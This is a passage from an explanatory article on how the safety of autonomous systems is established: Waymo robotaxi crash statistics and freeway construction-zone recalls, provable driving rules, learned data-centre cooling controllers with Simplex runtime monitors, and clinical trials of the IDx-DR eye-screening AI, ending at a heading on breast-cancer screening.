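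Another objection is that the average human driver is too easy a comparison, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect on roads as they are now. It also cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering about 25 million miles, in which its cars had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven vehicles from the 2018 to 2021 model years.

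Injury figures for driverless taxis are affected by empty cars, since a taxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined 167 of the more serious driverless crashes from several companies and found that 52% of the cars were empty. Someone was hurt in 28% of these 167 crashes, against 66% of comparable crashes involving human drivers. The share was 44% when the driverless car was occupied, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap in injury rates. This finding concerns how harmful a crash is once it happens, and Jang cautions that trips with passengers may differ in route, time and speed. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with airbag deployments have fallen by as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence against the suggestion that empty cars explain most of the fall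 in injury crashes.

The types of crashes also fit the claim that the cars drive well. Waymo had 15 injury crashes at intersections, where human drivers would have had about 404. The difference was smaller for rear-end collisions, with 88 against 169. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed the company's reports on 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. The review found only one case in which a moving Waymo hit someone and could plausibly have been partly responsible, when it struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

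Most of Waymo's own mistakes were stops in bad places, and its crash count can miss the consequences. In October 2025, a Waymo that was not equipped for freeways took a wrong turn onto US 101 and stopped in the right lane. An SUV tried to get around it and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo's count excludes this crash because nothing touched the Waymo. The company uses this rule because police records also omit vehicles that nobody hit. That is a sound reason, but the rule leaves out a kind of harm that a very cautious car might cause more often than a human driver.

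### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, ran its own comparison for July 2021 to December 2024 in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It removed minor incidents from the automated data instead of adding an estimate of unreported crashes to the human data.

The researchers started with 1,692 federal reports from all operators, which described 977 separate incidents. They dropped incidents that happened off public roads, those in which a person was driving, and those that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate arm coming down on a car. They read the operator's written account of each of the remaining 736 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. A deployed airbag always counted as a reason to report, but damage to an expensive sensor did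 not, because an ordinary car has no such sensor. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed any disagreements.

They judged 22% of the crashes reportable or possibly reportable. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo without a driver. Over about 50 million miles, this gave a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas. With only 64 crashes, chance alone could put the reduction anywhere from about 59% to 75%, and the judgements about what a reasonable person would report add uncertainty that is harder to quantify. For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often.

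The two studies agree much less about individual cities:

| City | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, to December 2024 | Waymo: injury crashes, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower | 90% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 65% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher | 84% lower |

The IIHS figure for Austin means little because Waymo had only just begun operating there. For San Francisco, the studies cover different years and different kinds of crash, but the choice of benchmark probably matters too. Waymo weights its human benchmark towards the busy districts where its taxis drive. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including quieter places with fewer crashes, which makes human drivers look better. A claim that driverless taxis are a certain percentage safer "in San Francisco" therefore depends heavily on which human drivers they are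 compared with.

IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because federal rules require operators to report crashes but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo voluntarily publishes adequate mileage figures. The researchers also found 50 reportable crashes by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that has since shut down its robotaxi programme, and 10 by Amazon's Zoox. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says that these counts don't show how often the two companies' vehicles crash. IIHS president David Harkey considers the federal system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion of driverless taxis. Teoh and colleagues add that their own method cannot continue for long, because it relies on people reading a growing number of crash reports.

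### What the miles show about deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately because, it says, it has not driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful comparison. It counts deaths with serious injuries so that the analysis still includes every fatal crash.

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), concluded that comparing driverless cars with human drivers through test driving alone would take millions and possibly billions of miles. Its best-known figure, reported in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, is about 275 million miles. This comes from the zero-failure bound, which divides 3 by the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet that drove this far without a death would have shown, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

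Waymo's 271.3 million miles are very close to this number, but the number assumes no deaths. A single death would raise it to about 435 million miles. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal reports up to the end of 2024, when Waymo had driven only about 50 million driverless miles. That record shows only that the death rate was below about 6 per 100 million miles, a limit five and a half times the human rate.

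The human rate includes deaths regardless of blame, so a fair test must do the same for the taxis. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man in Dallas died in August 2026 after a car struck him and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane. His death came after the period Waymo analysed and outside its five areas, but a tester would have to count it in any later total that included Dallas.

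Passing the test would also not show how much safer the cars were. Over 275 million miles, human drivers would cause about 3.0 deaths on average and a fleet that was 20% safer would cause 2.4, which is too small a difference to detect from one fleet's record. The much-quoted estimate that demonstrating a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles comes from *Driving to Safety*. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises this and similar estimates for using a bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are very few crashes, and proposes a method designed for zero to ten fatal crashes.

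The more basic problem is that the bound treats every mile as a trial of the same system under the same conditions. Waymo's total combines miles driven by every version of its software and hardware since driverless service began. The company says that dividing the miles by version would leave too few in each group for a meaningful result. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026), a paper on insurance pricing, argues that each software release changes the risk abruptly, whereas human drivers' habits change slowly.

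Waymo (2026) reported in June that its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week. A release in use for five weeks would therefore have driven about 20 million miles. If nobody had died in those miles, the upper bound on that release's death rate would be 15 per 100 million miles, nearly fourteen times the human rate, regardless of how well earlier releases had done.

The same difficulty arises with cities. In Jang's data, more than 90% of the miles came from three metropolitan areas. A city's own record had between 12% and 46% of the weight in Jang's estimate of its crash rate, and the rest came from the wider pool. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, by Potter, reports that Waymo now runs driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas. Waymo's analysis covers five, none of which has much snow.

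Miles driven on older releases are still some evidence about the current one, because successive releases presumably have a lot in common and Waymo tests each candidate against its own acceptance criteria before putting it on the road. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* suggests asking how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already had, since nobody would build such a vehicle without extensive precautions. The contributor still finds it useful to calculate what the miles would prove if nothing had changed, because even then they would not support some safety claims. Carol Flannagan, a road safety researcher at the University of Michigan, considers the consistency of Waymo's results across cities a point in their favour. That consistency makes it more likely that the next release and the next city will also do well, but it cannot provide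 the 95% guarantee.

### Construction zones on the freeway

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone on April 11, 2026, and five more did so on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it made changes. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into an active construction area.

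Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. The company stopped freeway service again and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. The recall was a software update that Waymo installed on its own cars. The new version was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car down when it might be in one. Waymo resumed freeway rides from June 25 and had updated every car by June 29.

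Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between October 1 and November 6, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a report on the later recall filings in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. After Waymo limited where its cars could go, another three entered a marked construction area on November 9.

On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department cited three taxis that had entered a closure on US 101 near Burlingame and another that had tried to pass highway patrol cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect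 and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned the closed lanes, for which Waymo had only an interim remedy. The other followed a collision in May at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. The car correctly stopped at the officer's signal, but passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer. When they had gone, the car drove on without permission and hit another vehicle. Waymo completed the update for this fault on November 6.

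School buses have posed a similar problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing. All the affected cars received new software. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations came after the update.

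### Why the average did not reveal the problem

None of this contradicts the 82% reduction in injury crashes. The comparison excludes freeways, where the construction zones were. Waymo also says the autumn entries into closed lanes caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not appear in a crash count even if it covered freeways.

Suppose, however, that each of the 24 entries in the two sets of filings had carried a one-in-twenty chance of seriously injuring someone. We would expect about one serious crash, compared with the 55 that Waymo estimates it has avoided, so the average would hardly change. But the people working behind the cones would bear most of the added risk, while the benefit is spread over everyone who uses the streets, so a regulator can reasonably accept the average and still forbid the behaviour.

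The failures also came in clusters. Seven people would be unlikely to drive through the same line of cones on the same day, but seven cars running the same software might well, because whatever misled one could mislead the rest. Their miles are therefore not independent trials. A single software release can introduce a fault across the whole fleet or remove it.

It is hard to confirm that such a fault is gone. If cars wrongly entered one in every 1,000 closures and an update was meant to cut this to one in 10,000, Waymo's cars would have to encounter about 30,000 closures without wrongly entering any to show with 95% confidence that the update had worked. Waymo's July 2 filing on the June recall lists events but not how many closures the cars passed correctly, so it is impossible to tell whether the update made the problem rarer, or whether human drivers make the same mistake more or less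 often. Simulated and staged closures can add many more trials, if they resemble real ones.

Raw counts can mislead in the other direction. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, when the company put more of them on the road. The newspaper's analysis of federal data found that crashes per million miles were falling.

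### A rule that can be proved

In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and two colleagues at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance and self-driving technology, published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical rules for driving. The rules cover following distance, cutting in, right of way and places where the view is blocked. The aim is to prove that a car that obeys the rules will never cause a crash. Other drivers may still hit it, as they did in most of the 78 crashes described above.

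The simplest rule gives the distance a car must keep from the one in front. It assumes a bad case in which the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car keeps accelerating until it responds and then brakes only gently:

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B

v₁ is the speed of the rear car and v₂ is the speed of the front car. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond, during which it accelerates at a rate of at most a, and then brakes at a rate of at least b. The front car brakes at a rate of at most B. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

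Take two cars travelling at 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and braking of 4 for the rear car and 8 for the front car:

1. During the response time, the rear car travels 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres and speeds up to 21 metres per second.
2. It then needs 21² / 8 = 55.1 metres to stop, which makes 65.4 metres in all.
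3. The front car stops in 20² / 16 = 25 metres.
4. The rear car must therefore start at least 65.4 − 25 = 40.4 metres behind.

This is close to the two-second gap that many driving instructors recommend. If the rear car keeps this distance, and brakes as required whenever the gap becomes too short, it cannot hit the front car under the stated assumptions. The proof holds for every combination of speeds, including those never tested. It also does not depend on how the car chooses its route or manoeuvres, so a manufacturer can use RSS as a runtime safeguard for a car driven by a trained model.

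Someone still has to choose the values. If a wet road reduces the rear car's braking to 3 metres per second squared, the required distance rises to almost 59 metres. Very cautious values would cover nearly every case, but the gaps would be so long that other drivers would keep moving into them.

The formula also takes the positions and speeds of both cars as given, and doesn't cover the cameras, radar or trained models that detect objects. If the rear car notices the braking half a second later than assumed, it needs a gap of 56.5 metres, so it may crash if it is following at 40.4 metres. If it does not detect the front car at all, it cannot apply the rule. To address this, Mobileye runs separate perception systems, one with cameras and another with radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), so that an object goes undetected only if both miss it. If each missed one in 10,000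 objects and the errors were independent, both would miss one in 100 million. But bad weather or an unusual object could make both systems fail together, and only measurement can show how often that happens.

The safe-distance rule would not have kept Waymo's cars out of the construction zones either. A car can drive between two cones into a closed lane while staying more than 40 metres from every other vehicle. To forbid this, the specification would have to define a closed lane, and the car would have to recognise one from cones, signs, parked trucks or a police officer's gestures. This kind of recognition failed in at least some of Waymo's cases, and nobody has a mathematical definition of it that could be used to prove it correct.

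### What outsiders can see

Waymo is unusually open about how its cars perform. Anyone can download its mileage by area, the federal report number for each crash in its analysis and the figures for human drivers it uses for comparison. Peer-reviewed journals have published its methods. Researchers can recalculate the 82% figure, although the mileage comes from the company.

Other companies disclose less. Understanding AI found that Tesla, which runs a smaller service in Austin, redacts almost all the important information in its federal crash reports. Without mileage, researchers can compare the types of crash but not how often crashes happen. Jang compared crash types in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* so that the study could include every operator, and found that single-vehicle crashes and crashes while turning across oncoming traffic each make up a relatively small share of driverless cars'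 crashes. Even these comparisons rely on accounts written by the companies. Among crashes for which the federal form recorded an airbag deployment, Jang's language model rated 18% as too minor to report to the police because the written account never mentioned the airbag.

Regulators can demand more information than the public sees. NHTSA can open an investigation and press for a recall, and California can make Waymo demonstrate a fix before it returns to the freeway. But neither licenses each software release against a published failure rate. Waymo decides when a version is ready, using criteria it has published and an assurance case, which it calls a safety case. Federal crash reports are poorly suited to finding faults that have not yet caused a crash, such as driving through a road closure. The public learned about those faults from passengers, videos and Waymo's recall filings.

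Nobody outside the company can see why a car made a particular decision. After the collision with the child in Santa Monica, Waymo said that its car had braked from 17 to 6 mph, and that a human driver could not have stopped as quickly. *Understanding AI* asks whether the car should have been going more slowly to begin with, since it was school drop-off time and the car was 40 feet from a zone with a 15 mph limit. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious accidents, are examining the case.

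## Learned controllers for cooling data centres and buildings

Cooling is one of the easier places to let a learned system act without a person approving each decision. A poor setting mostly wastes electricity, and if a room does start to overheat, the thermometers usually show it some minutes before anything is damaged, whereas a self-driving car that fails to recognise a closed lane may hit someone within seconds. Operators can also go back to an ordinary controller that does the job adequately.

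Large buildings and data centres often use water to remove heat. Chillers, which work like big refrigerators, cool the water that pumps send around the building. The heat passes into a second loop of water, and cooling towers release it outdoors. The same amount of cooling can take more or less electricity. If the towers run harder, for example, they use more power but supply the chillers with colder water, so the chillers use less. The best balance depends on the weather, the demand for cooling and which machines are running. Conventional plants follow fixed rules written by engineers, and these rules are too coarse to achieve that balance every time.

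### How a learned controller picks its settings

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a controller called BCOOLER, which Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind tested with Trane, a supplier of building management systems. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its decisions by acting and recording the results. Every five minutes it goes through these steps:

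1. It reads 50 measurements, such as temperatures and flow rates.
2. It generates about 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, such as each chiller's water temperature and the number of pumps running. All of them respect 59 limits on the settings, which the engineers agreed with the building managers.
3. For each combination, ten neural networks predict the plant's average power use over the next 15 minutes. They also predict how high or low 24 critical measurements will go.
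4. It discards every combination that it expects to push one of those measurements past its limit.
5. It usually picks the cheapest of the rest. In 5% of cases it tries a promising but uncertain combination instead, to learn from the result.

The ten networks started from different random weights, so the spread of their predictions roughly measures uncertainty. BCOOLER adds one standard deviation to the average prediction as a safety margin. Suppose the supply water must stay at or below 45°F and the networks predict 44.5°F on average, with a standard deviation of 0.7°F. BCOOLER treats this as 45.2°F and rejects the combination. It handles power the same way, so it prefers a prediction of 310 kW with a standard deviation of 5 kW to one of 300 kW with a standard deviation of 20 kW.

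The limits on settings are certain to hold because the program never sends a forbidden setting. The limits on the resulting temperatures hold only if the predictions are right, and Luo and colleagues considered these limits impossible to guarantee.

Early versions of the networks often made predictions without using the settings at all. The old controller had rarely changed many of the settings, so a network could predict its data well from the other measurements alone. Such a network would do well on an ordinary accuracy test but be useless for choosing between settings. The team therefore wrote dozens of checks based on engineering knowledge, such as whether predicted power use fell when one chiller ran instead of two at low demand. The team came to rely mainly on these checks, rather than the average error, when deciding whether to deploy a new version. It also left the number of running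 chillers to hand-written rules, because that choice has effects for hours.

### Google's safeguards in 2018

BCOOLER grew out of a system for Google's own data centres. From 2016, an AI program recommended settings, which staff carried out. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, reported that a new version was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres. They listed eight safeguards. Before sending an instruction, the program rejects actions in which it has low confidence and checks the chosen action against limits set by the operators. The program runs in the cloud, so the control system at the data centre checks the instructions again against its own limits. If the AI still breaks a limit, the plant switches automatically to a neutral state. Operators can also take over at any time, and the old rules then resume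 control without a sudden jump in the settings.

Google also kept the AI within a narrow range of settings, accepting smaller savings. The reported improvement in cooling efficiency still rose from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later. This was measured against the data centres' own past performance, so other changes over the same period could have contributed to the gain. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that later researchers criticised Google's claim of a 40% reduction from the 2016 system for a lack of peer review and reproducibility.

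### Live tests against the old rules

The BCOOLER experiments had a much better comparison. At each of two sites, BCOOLER and Trane's rule-based controller ran the same plant on alternate days for three months. The researchers left out the first two hours after each switch, when the previous controller's decisions still affected the plant. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand.

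BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the first site as a university campus and the second as a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The engineers had tuned Trane's rules before the test, so the savings over an average plant might well have been larger. However, the tests took place between the warm and cool seasons, and BCOOLER saved less when the weather was hot and demand was high. A plant running near full capacity leaves a controller few options. The team also fixed software and relaxed some limits during the tests, so the result is for a controller with expert engineers on hand.

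Both controllers sometimes broke the temperature limits, at comparable rates. The old rules took over automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a set tolerance, or if no combination of settings satisfied all the limits. Someone at Trane then had to flip a switch before BCOOLER could resume.

### Newer field results

Both systems are now several years old. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed recent test in a working data centre. The controller learned entirely from past operating records, without a simulator. During 2024 it ran for over 2,000 hours in two server rooms in China, where it set the fan speeds and water valves of the air-cooling units. The operator first let it control four units per room, then six, then all ten or eleven.

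Zhan and colleagues report energy savings of 14% to 21% and no breach of the 25°C limit in the aisles that supply cold air. The savings figure covers only the air-cooling units, which used about 4% to 6% as much electricity as the servers. The controller tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly wider, which can shift some work to the chillers, which the figure excludes. The 21% figure also comes from comparing 24 hours in November with a daytime period in early May. A longer test, which ran the learned controller for two weeks and then the conventional one for two weeks, is more convincing. The learned controller was more efficient at every level of server load, though it ran only four units. Four of the paper's co-authors are from Global Data Solutions, a company that part-funded the work.

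The clean temperature record is encouraging but short. Even if every hour were an independent trial, 2,000 hours without a breach would show only that breaches occur in fewer than about 13 hours a year. The record also cannot be generalised to all learned controllers. Two others used less energy in the team's small test room but were poor at keeping within the temperature limit.

Other operators report gains on narrower measures. Meta's *simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports that fan energy fell by 20% and water use by 4% on average in one pilot region. Phaidra (2026), a company that Gao co-founded after leaving DeepMind, reports live tests on liquid-cooled AI computers. Its controller reads the computers' power use and acts before the coolant warms up. According to the company's announcement, this cut temperature overshoots by 75% to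 80% compared with well-tuned conventional control.

Savings may not require reinforcement learning. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on a home heat pump. Model predictive control plans ahead using an explicit model of the building. Compared with a constant temperature setting, reinforcement learning saved 20.9% (95% interval 2.6% to 38.3%) and model predictive control saved 18.1% (4.4% to 30.9%). These intervals are too wide to show which method is better.

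Many published controllers have never run a real plant. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an earlier review in which only 11% of reinforcement learning studies were carried out in a real building. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, found a 4.09% saving, but in a simulated copy of a data centre. They also cite industry surveys in which the share of respondents who trusted AI to make operating decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024, partly because operators could not see how it reached them.

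### The Simplex architecture

The standard design for a runtime safeguard is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. An unproven controller normally runs the plant. A monitor checks whether the plant could still be brought back to safety after the controller's next action. If not, a simple trusted controller takes over. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating "capability" from "authority".

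The monitor depends on the distinction between admissible and recoverable states in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020). A state is admissible if it satisfies every safety limit. It is recoverable if the trusted controller, starting from there, can keep the plant within the limits from then on. A room can therefore be within its limit now even though the trusted controller can no longer keep it there.

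Suppose a server room must never exceed 27°C. With the cooling off, it warms by at most 0.2°C a minute. The monitor takes a reading every five minutes. The trusted controller turns the cooling fully on, which may take ten minutes to stop the warming.

1. The room can warm by 2°C while the full cooling takes effect, so the trusted controller must take over at 25°C or below.
2. The room can warm by another 1°C between readings, so the monitor must hand over control whenever it reads more than 24°C.
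3. In the worst case, the monitor reads exactly 24°C and the learned controller then turns the cooling off. The next reading is 25°C, the trusted controller takes over, and the temperature peaks at 27°C.

If the monitor checked only that the next reading would be within the limit, it would leave the learned controller in charge at 26°C, even though the next reading could be 27°C and the peak 29°C. In general, the learned controller may stay in charge only while the temperature is at most L − r(t + d), where L is the limit, r is the maximum warming rate, t is the time between readings and d is the delay before full cooling takes effect.

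This argument does not depend on how the learned controller works. It could be a neural network of any size, or a program that picks settings at random, and the room would still stay at or below 27°C. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove a general version of this result in which even the backup controller can be unproven. Their monitor always keeps a backup plan it has already checked. It accepts a new action only if it can also verify a complete plan for staying safe afterwards. Otherwise, it follows the stored plan. In a simulation of 15 F-16 aircraft crossing a circle, the neural networks alone caused a collision, but with the monitor the aircraft stayed 1,500 feet apart.

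The proof also still holds after retraining, which matters for a controller like BCOOLER that retrained every day. The alternative is to prove something about the learned controller itself. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) does this for a simulated home by bounding how sharply the network's output can change with its input. A new version of the network would need a new proof. Safety Nets, which store corrections to a collision avoidance network, require a table of correct answers, and nobody has one for a cooling plant.

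A Simplex proof does not show that the learned controller will save energy. Mehmood and colleagues point out that a monitor could guarantee safety by rejecting every new plan. If the server room in the example normally ran at 24.5°C, the trusted controller would be in charge nearly all the time, and the learned one would save almost nothing. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the trusted controller in the original design kept control permanently once it had taken over, whereas in their version it can return control to the learned one.

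Google's and Trane's safeguards resemble Simplex, but they don't provide the same guarantee. BCOOLER relied on its own learned networks to predict temperatures, and it returned automatically to the old rules only after a limit had been broken. That is reasonable when a small overshoot makes some offices stuffy. Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, describe a hotel cooling system with fixed limits that no learned part can change. So far it has run only in the background on 104 units, which did not carry out its commands. One limit stops a valve from moving by more than 10 percentage points every five minutes. This guarantees that the valve won't jump suddenly, but it doesn't guarantee the room's temperature, because a closed valve would need at least 50 minutes to open fully.

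### Conditions for the proof

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that this approach requires proof that the monitor, the switch and the trusted controller are correct, rather than the learned controller. These parts are simple enough to verify, but the plant must also have a known safe action. Full cooling is usually safe unless a chiller has failed. For a car, Mehmood and colleagues suggest pulling over and stopping, but driverless taxis cannot always stop safely.

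The monitor also needs a reliable sensor. Luo and colleagues describe a chiller whose own sensor read 2°F higher than the one in the shared supply pipe. BCOOLER learned to request 47°F from that chiller to get 45°F water. If someone had then corrected the sensor, the same request would have produced water that was too warm until BCOOLER adapted. In the server room example, a thermometer that reads 1.5°C too low would allow a peak of 28.5°C. Engineers can lower the handover temperature to allow for such an error, but only if they know how large it can be. The monitor and trusted controller must also keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) warns that a fault in the operating system can crash either of them and void the guarantee.

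Finally, there must be enough time to recover. If the server room warmed by 1°C a minute instead of 0.2°C, the monitor would have to hand over control at 12°C, far colder than a server room normally runs. Phaidra says that computers training AI models can go from idle to full power within seconds, while conventional liquid cooling takes three to five minutes to respond. A conventional controller that took over during such a surge would act too late to prevent the temperature spike. The quickest safe response is to produce less heat, which the chips do by slowing down to protect themselves.

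## Clinical trials of AI screening for eye disease and breast cancer

When screening misses a disease, the patient is wrongly reassured and the error may go undiscovered for years, whereas a cooling controller's mistake soon shows up on a thermometer. Nobody can prove a screening program correct, because there is no exact specification of what disease looks like in a photograph. Medicine usually relies instead on clinical trials, in which researchers choose the patients, the measurements and the standard for success before they see any results.

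A large US trial tested software that decided on its own which people with diabetes needed to see an eye specialist, while a large Swedish trial tested software that helped radiologists read mammograms.

### IDx-DR: a result without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as doctors recommend. The AI system IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, lets a primary care clinic screen patients itself. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye, and within seconds the software reports whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy. No doctor reads the images. Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist, and the rest come back in 12 months.

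The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR in April 2018, the first time it had allowed an AI system in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis on its own. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) provided the main evidence. The trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at 10 US primary care sites. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. If the software rejected the images three times, they widened the patient's pupils with eye drops and tried again.

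Each participant also had a more thorough examination, which served as the reference standard. Certified photographers took stereo images covering more than twice as much of the retina, along with cross-sectional scans of its centre. Three expert readers in Wisconsin graded the photographs without seeing the software's results, and the majority grade was treated as correct. Because every participant had both tests, the trial did not need a control group.

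IDx, the system's maker, paid for the trial, but an outside company locked the software before the trial began, held the images and results, and kept IDx from accessing them until the trial ended. The researchers set the analysis plan beforehand, with input from the FDA.

| | Count | Estimate | 95% interval | Target | Level the test had to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 173 of 198 | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% | 85% | 75% |
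| Specificity | 556 of 621 | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% | 82.5% | 77.5% |
| Patients with usable images | 819 of 852 | 96.1% | 94.6% to 97.3% | | |

The specificity estimate differs slightly from the raw figure of 89.5% because the researchers recruited extra patients with high blood sugar and corrected for this. Abràmoff and colleagues write that the system exceeded its targets. The estimates of sensitivity and specificity did, but the confidence interval for sensitivity extends below the 85% target. The trial established with confidence that sensitivity was above 75%, and probably above about 82%.

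Another 40 participants had no complete reference grading. Even if the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7% and its specificity 89.8%. The software was better at finding serious disease, flagging 37 of the 38 participants whose photographs showed vision-threatening disease, including all 16 with the most advanced form of retinopathy. When the researchers also counted disease visible only on the scans, it flagged 47 of 51.

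An almost identical system had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues give several likely reasons for the drop of about ten points in the trial. In the laboratory study, experts had set the correct answers using the same limited photographs that the software analyzed, so neither could detect disease outside the frame. The clinic's novice photographers also produced poorer images, and the trial's patients were less selected. Clinics given only the laboratory figure would have expected the system to miss 3 in every 100 cases instead of 13.

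Suppose a clinic obtains usable photographs of 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have more than mild retinopathy. At the trial's rates:

- The software finds about 87 of the 100 and misses 13.
- It raises false alarms for about 84 of the other 900 and correctly clears 816.
- About half of the 171 patients it refers have the disease.
- About one in 64 of the 829 patients it clears has the disease, so a negative result lowers a patient's risk from 10% to about 1.5%.

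A false alarm sends the patient to a specialist, who can correct the mistake. Nobody checks the 13 missed patients until their next screening. The software could find the disease then, but its second result is not independent of its first.

A negative result also does not show whether a patient has other eye diseases. Six of the 11 participants with a possible sign of glaucoma received a negative result, as did 13 of the 26 with changes that can indicate macular degeneration. The trial was too small to measure the software's accuracy for either disease, and the FDA requires a warning that the device screens only for the conditions on its label.

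### Effects on care and use in ordinary clinics

An accurate test helps only people who take it. In the ACCESS trial, Wolf and colleagues randomly assigned some young people with diabetes to screening by an autonomous AI and compared them with the rest. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that the AI raised the share who completed their eye screening to 100%. This is plausible because patients are unlikely to miss a test given during an ordinary appointment. The result shows that more people were screened, but not that fewer lost their sight. The trial was also in young people, whereas the FDA authorised IDx-DR for patients aged 22 and over.

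*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* cites the maker's figure of more than 1,000 clinics using IDx-DR. The system's accuracy in those clinics is much harder to establish, because nobody examines the patients with negative results. Specialists can tell a clinic which positive results were false alarms, but the clinic does not learn how many cases the system missed. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes this as a tradeoff of removing the clinician, since more patients can have the test but the system no longer receives continual feedback.

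Testing software within a programme where people still grade the images avoids this problem. EyeArt, a competing product, detected 95.7% of referable retinopathy in 30,405 consecutive screening episodes from England's national programme. This shows that software can perform well on the full run of cases in a large public programme. The EyeArt and IDx-DR studies had different patients and reference standards, so the result does not show that EyeArt is better.

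Other makers have also run pivotal trials. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three such trials of AEYE-DS, with more than 1,200 patients. As with IDx-DR, some of the researchers work for the company that makes the system.

### MASAI: software that assists radiologists

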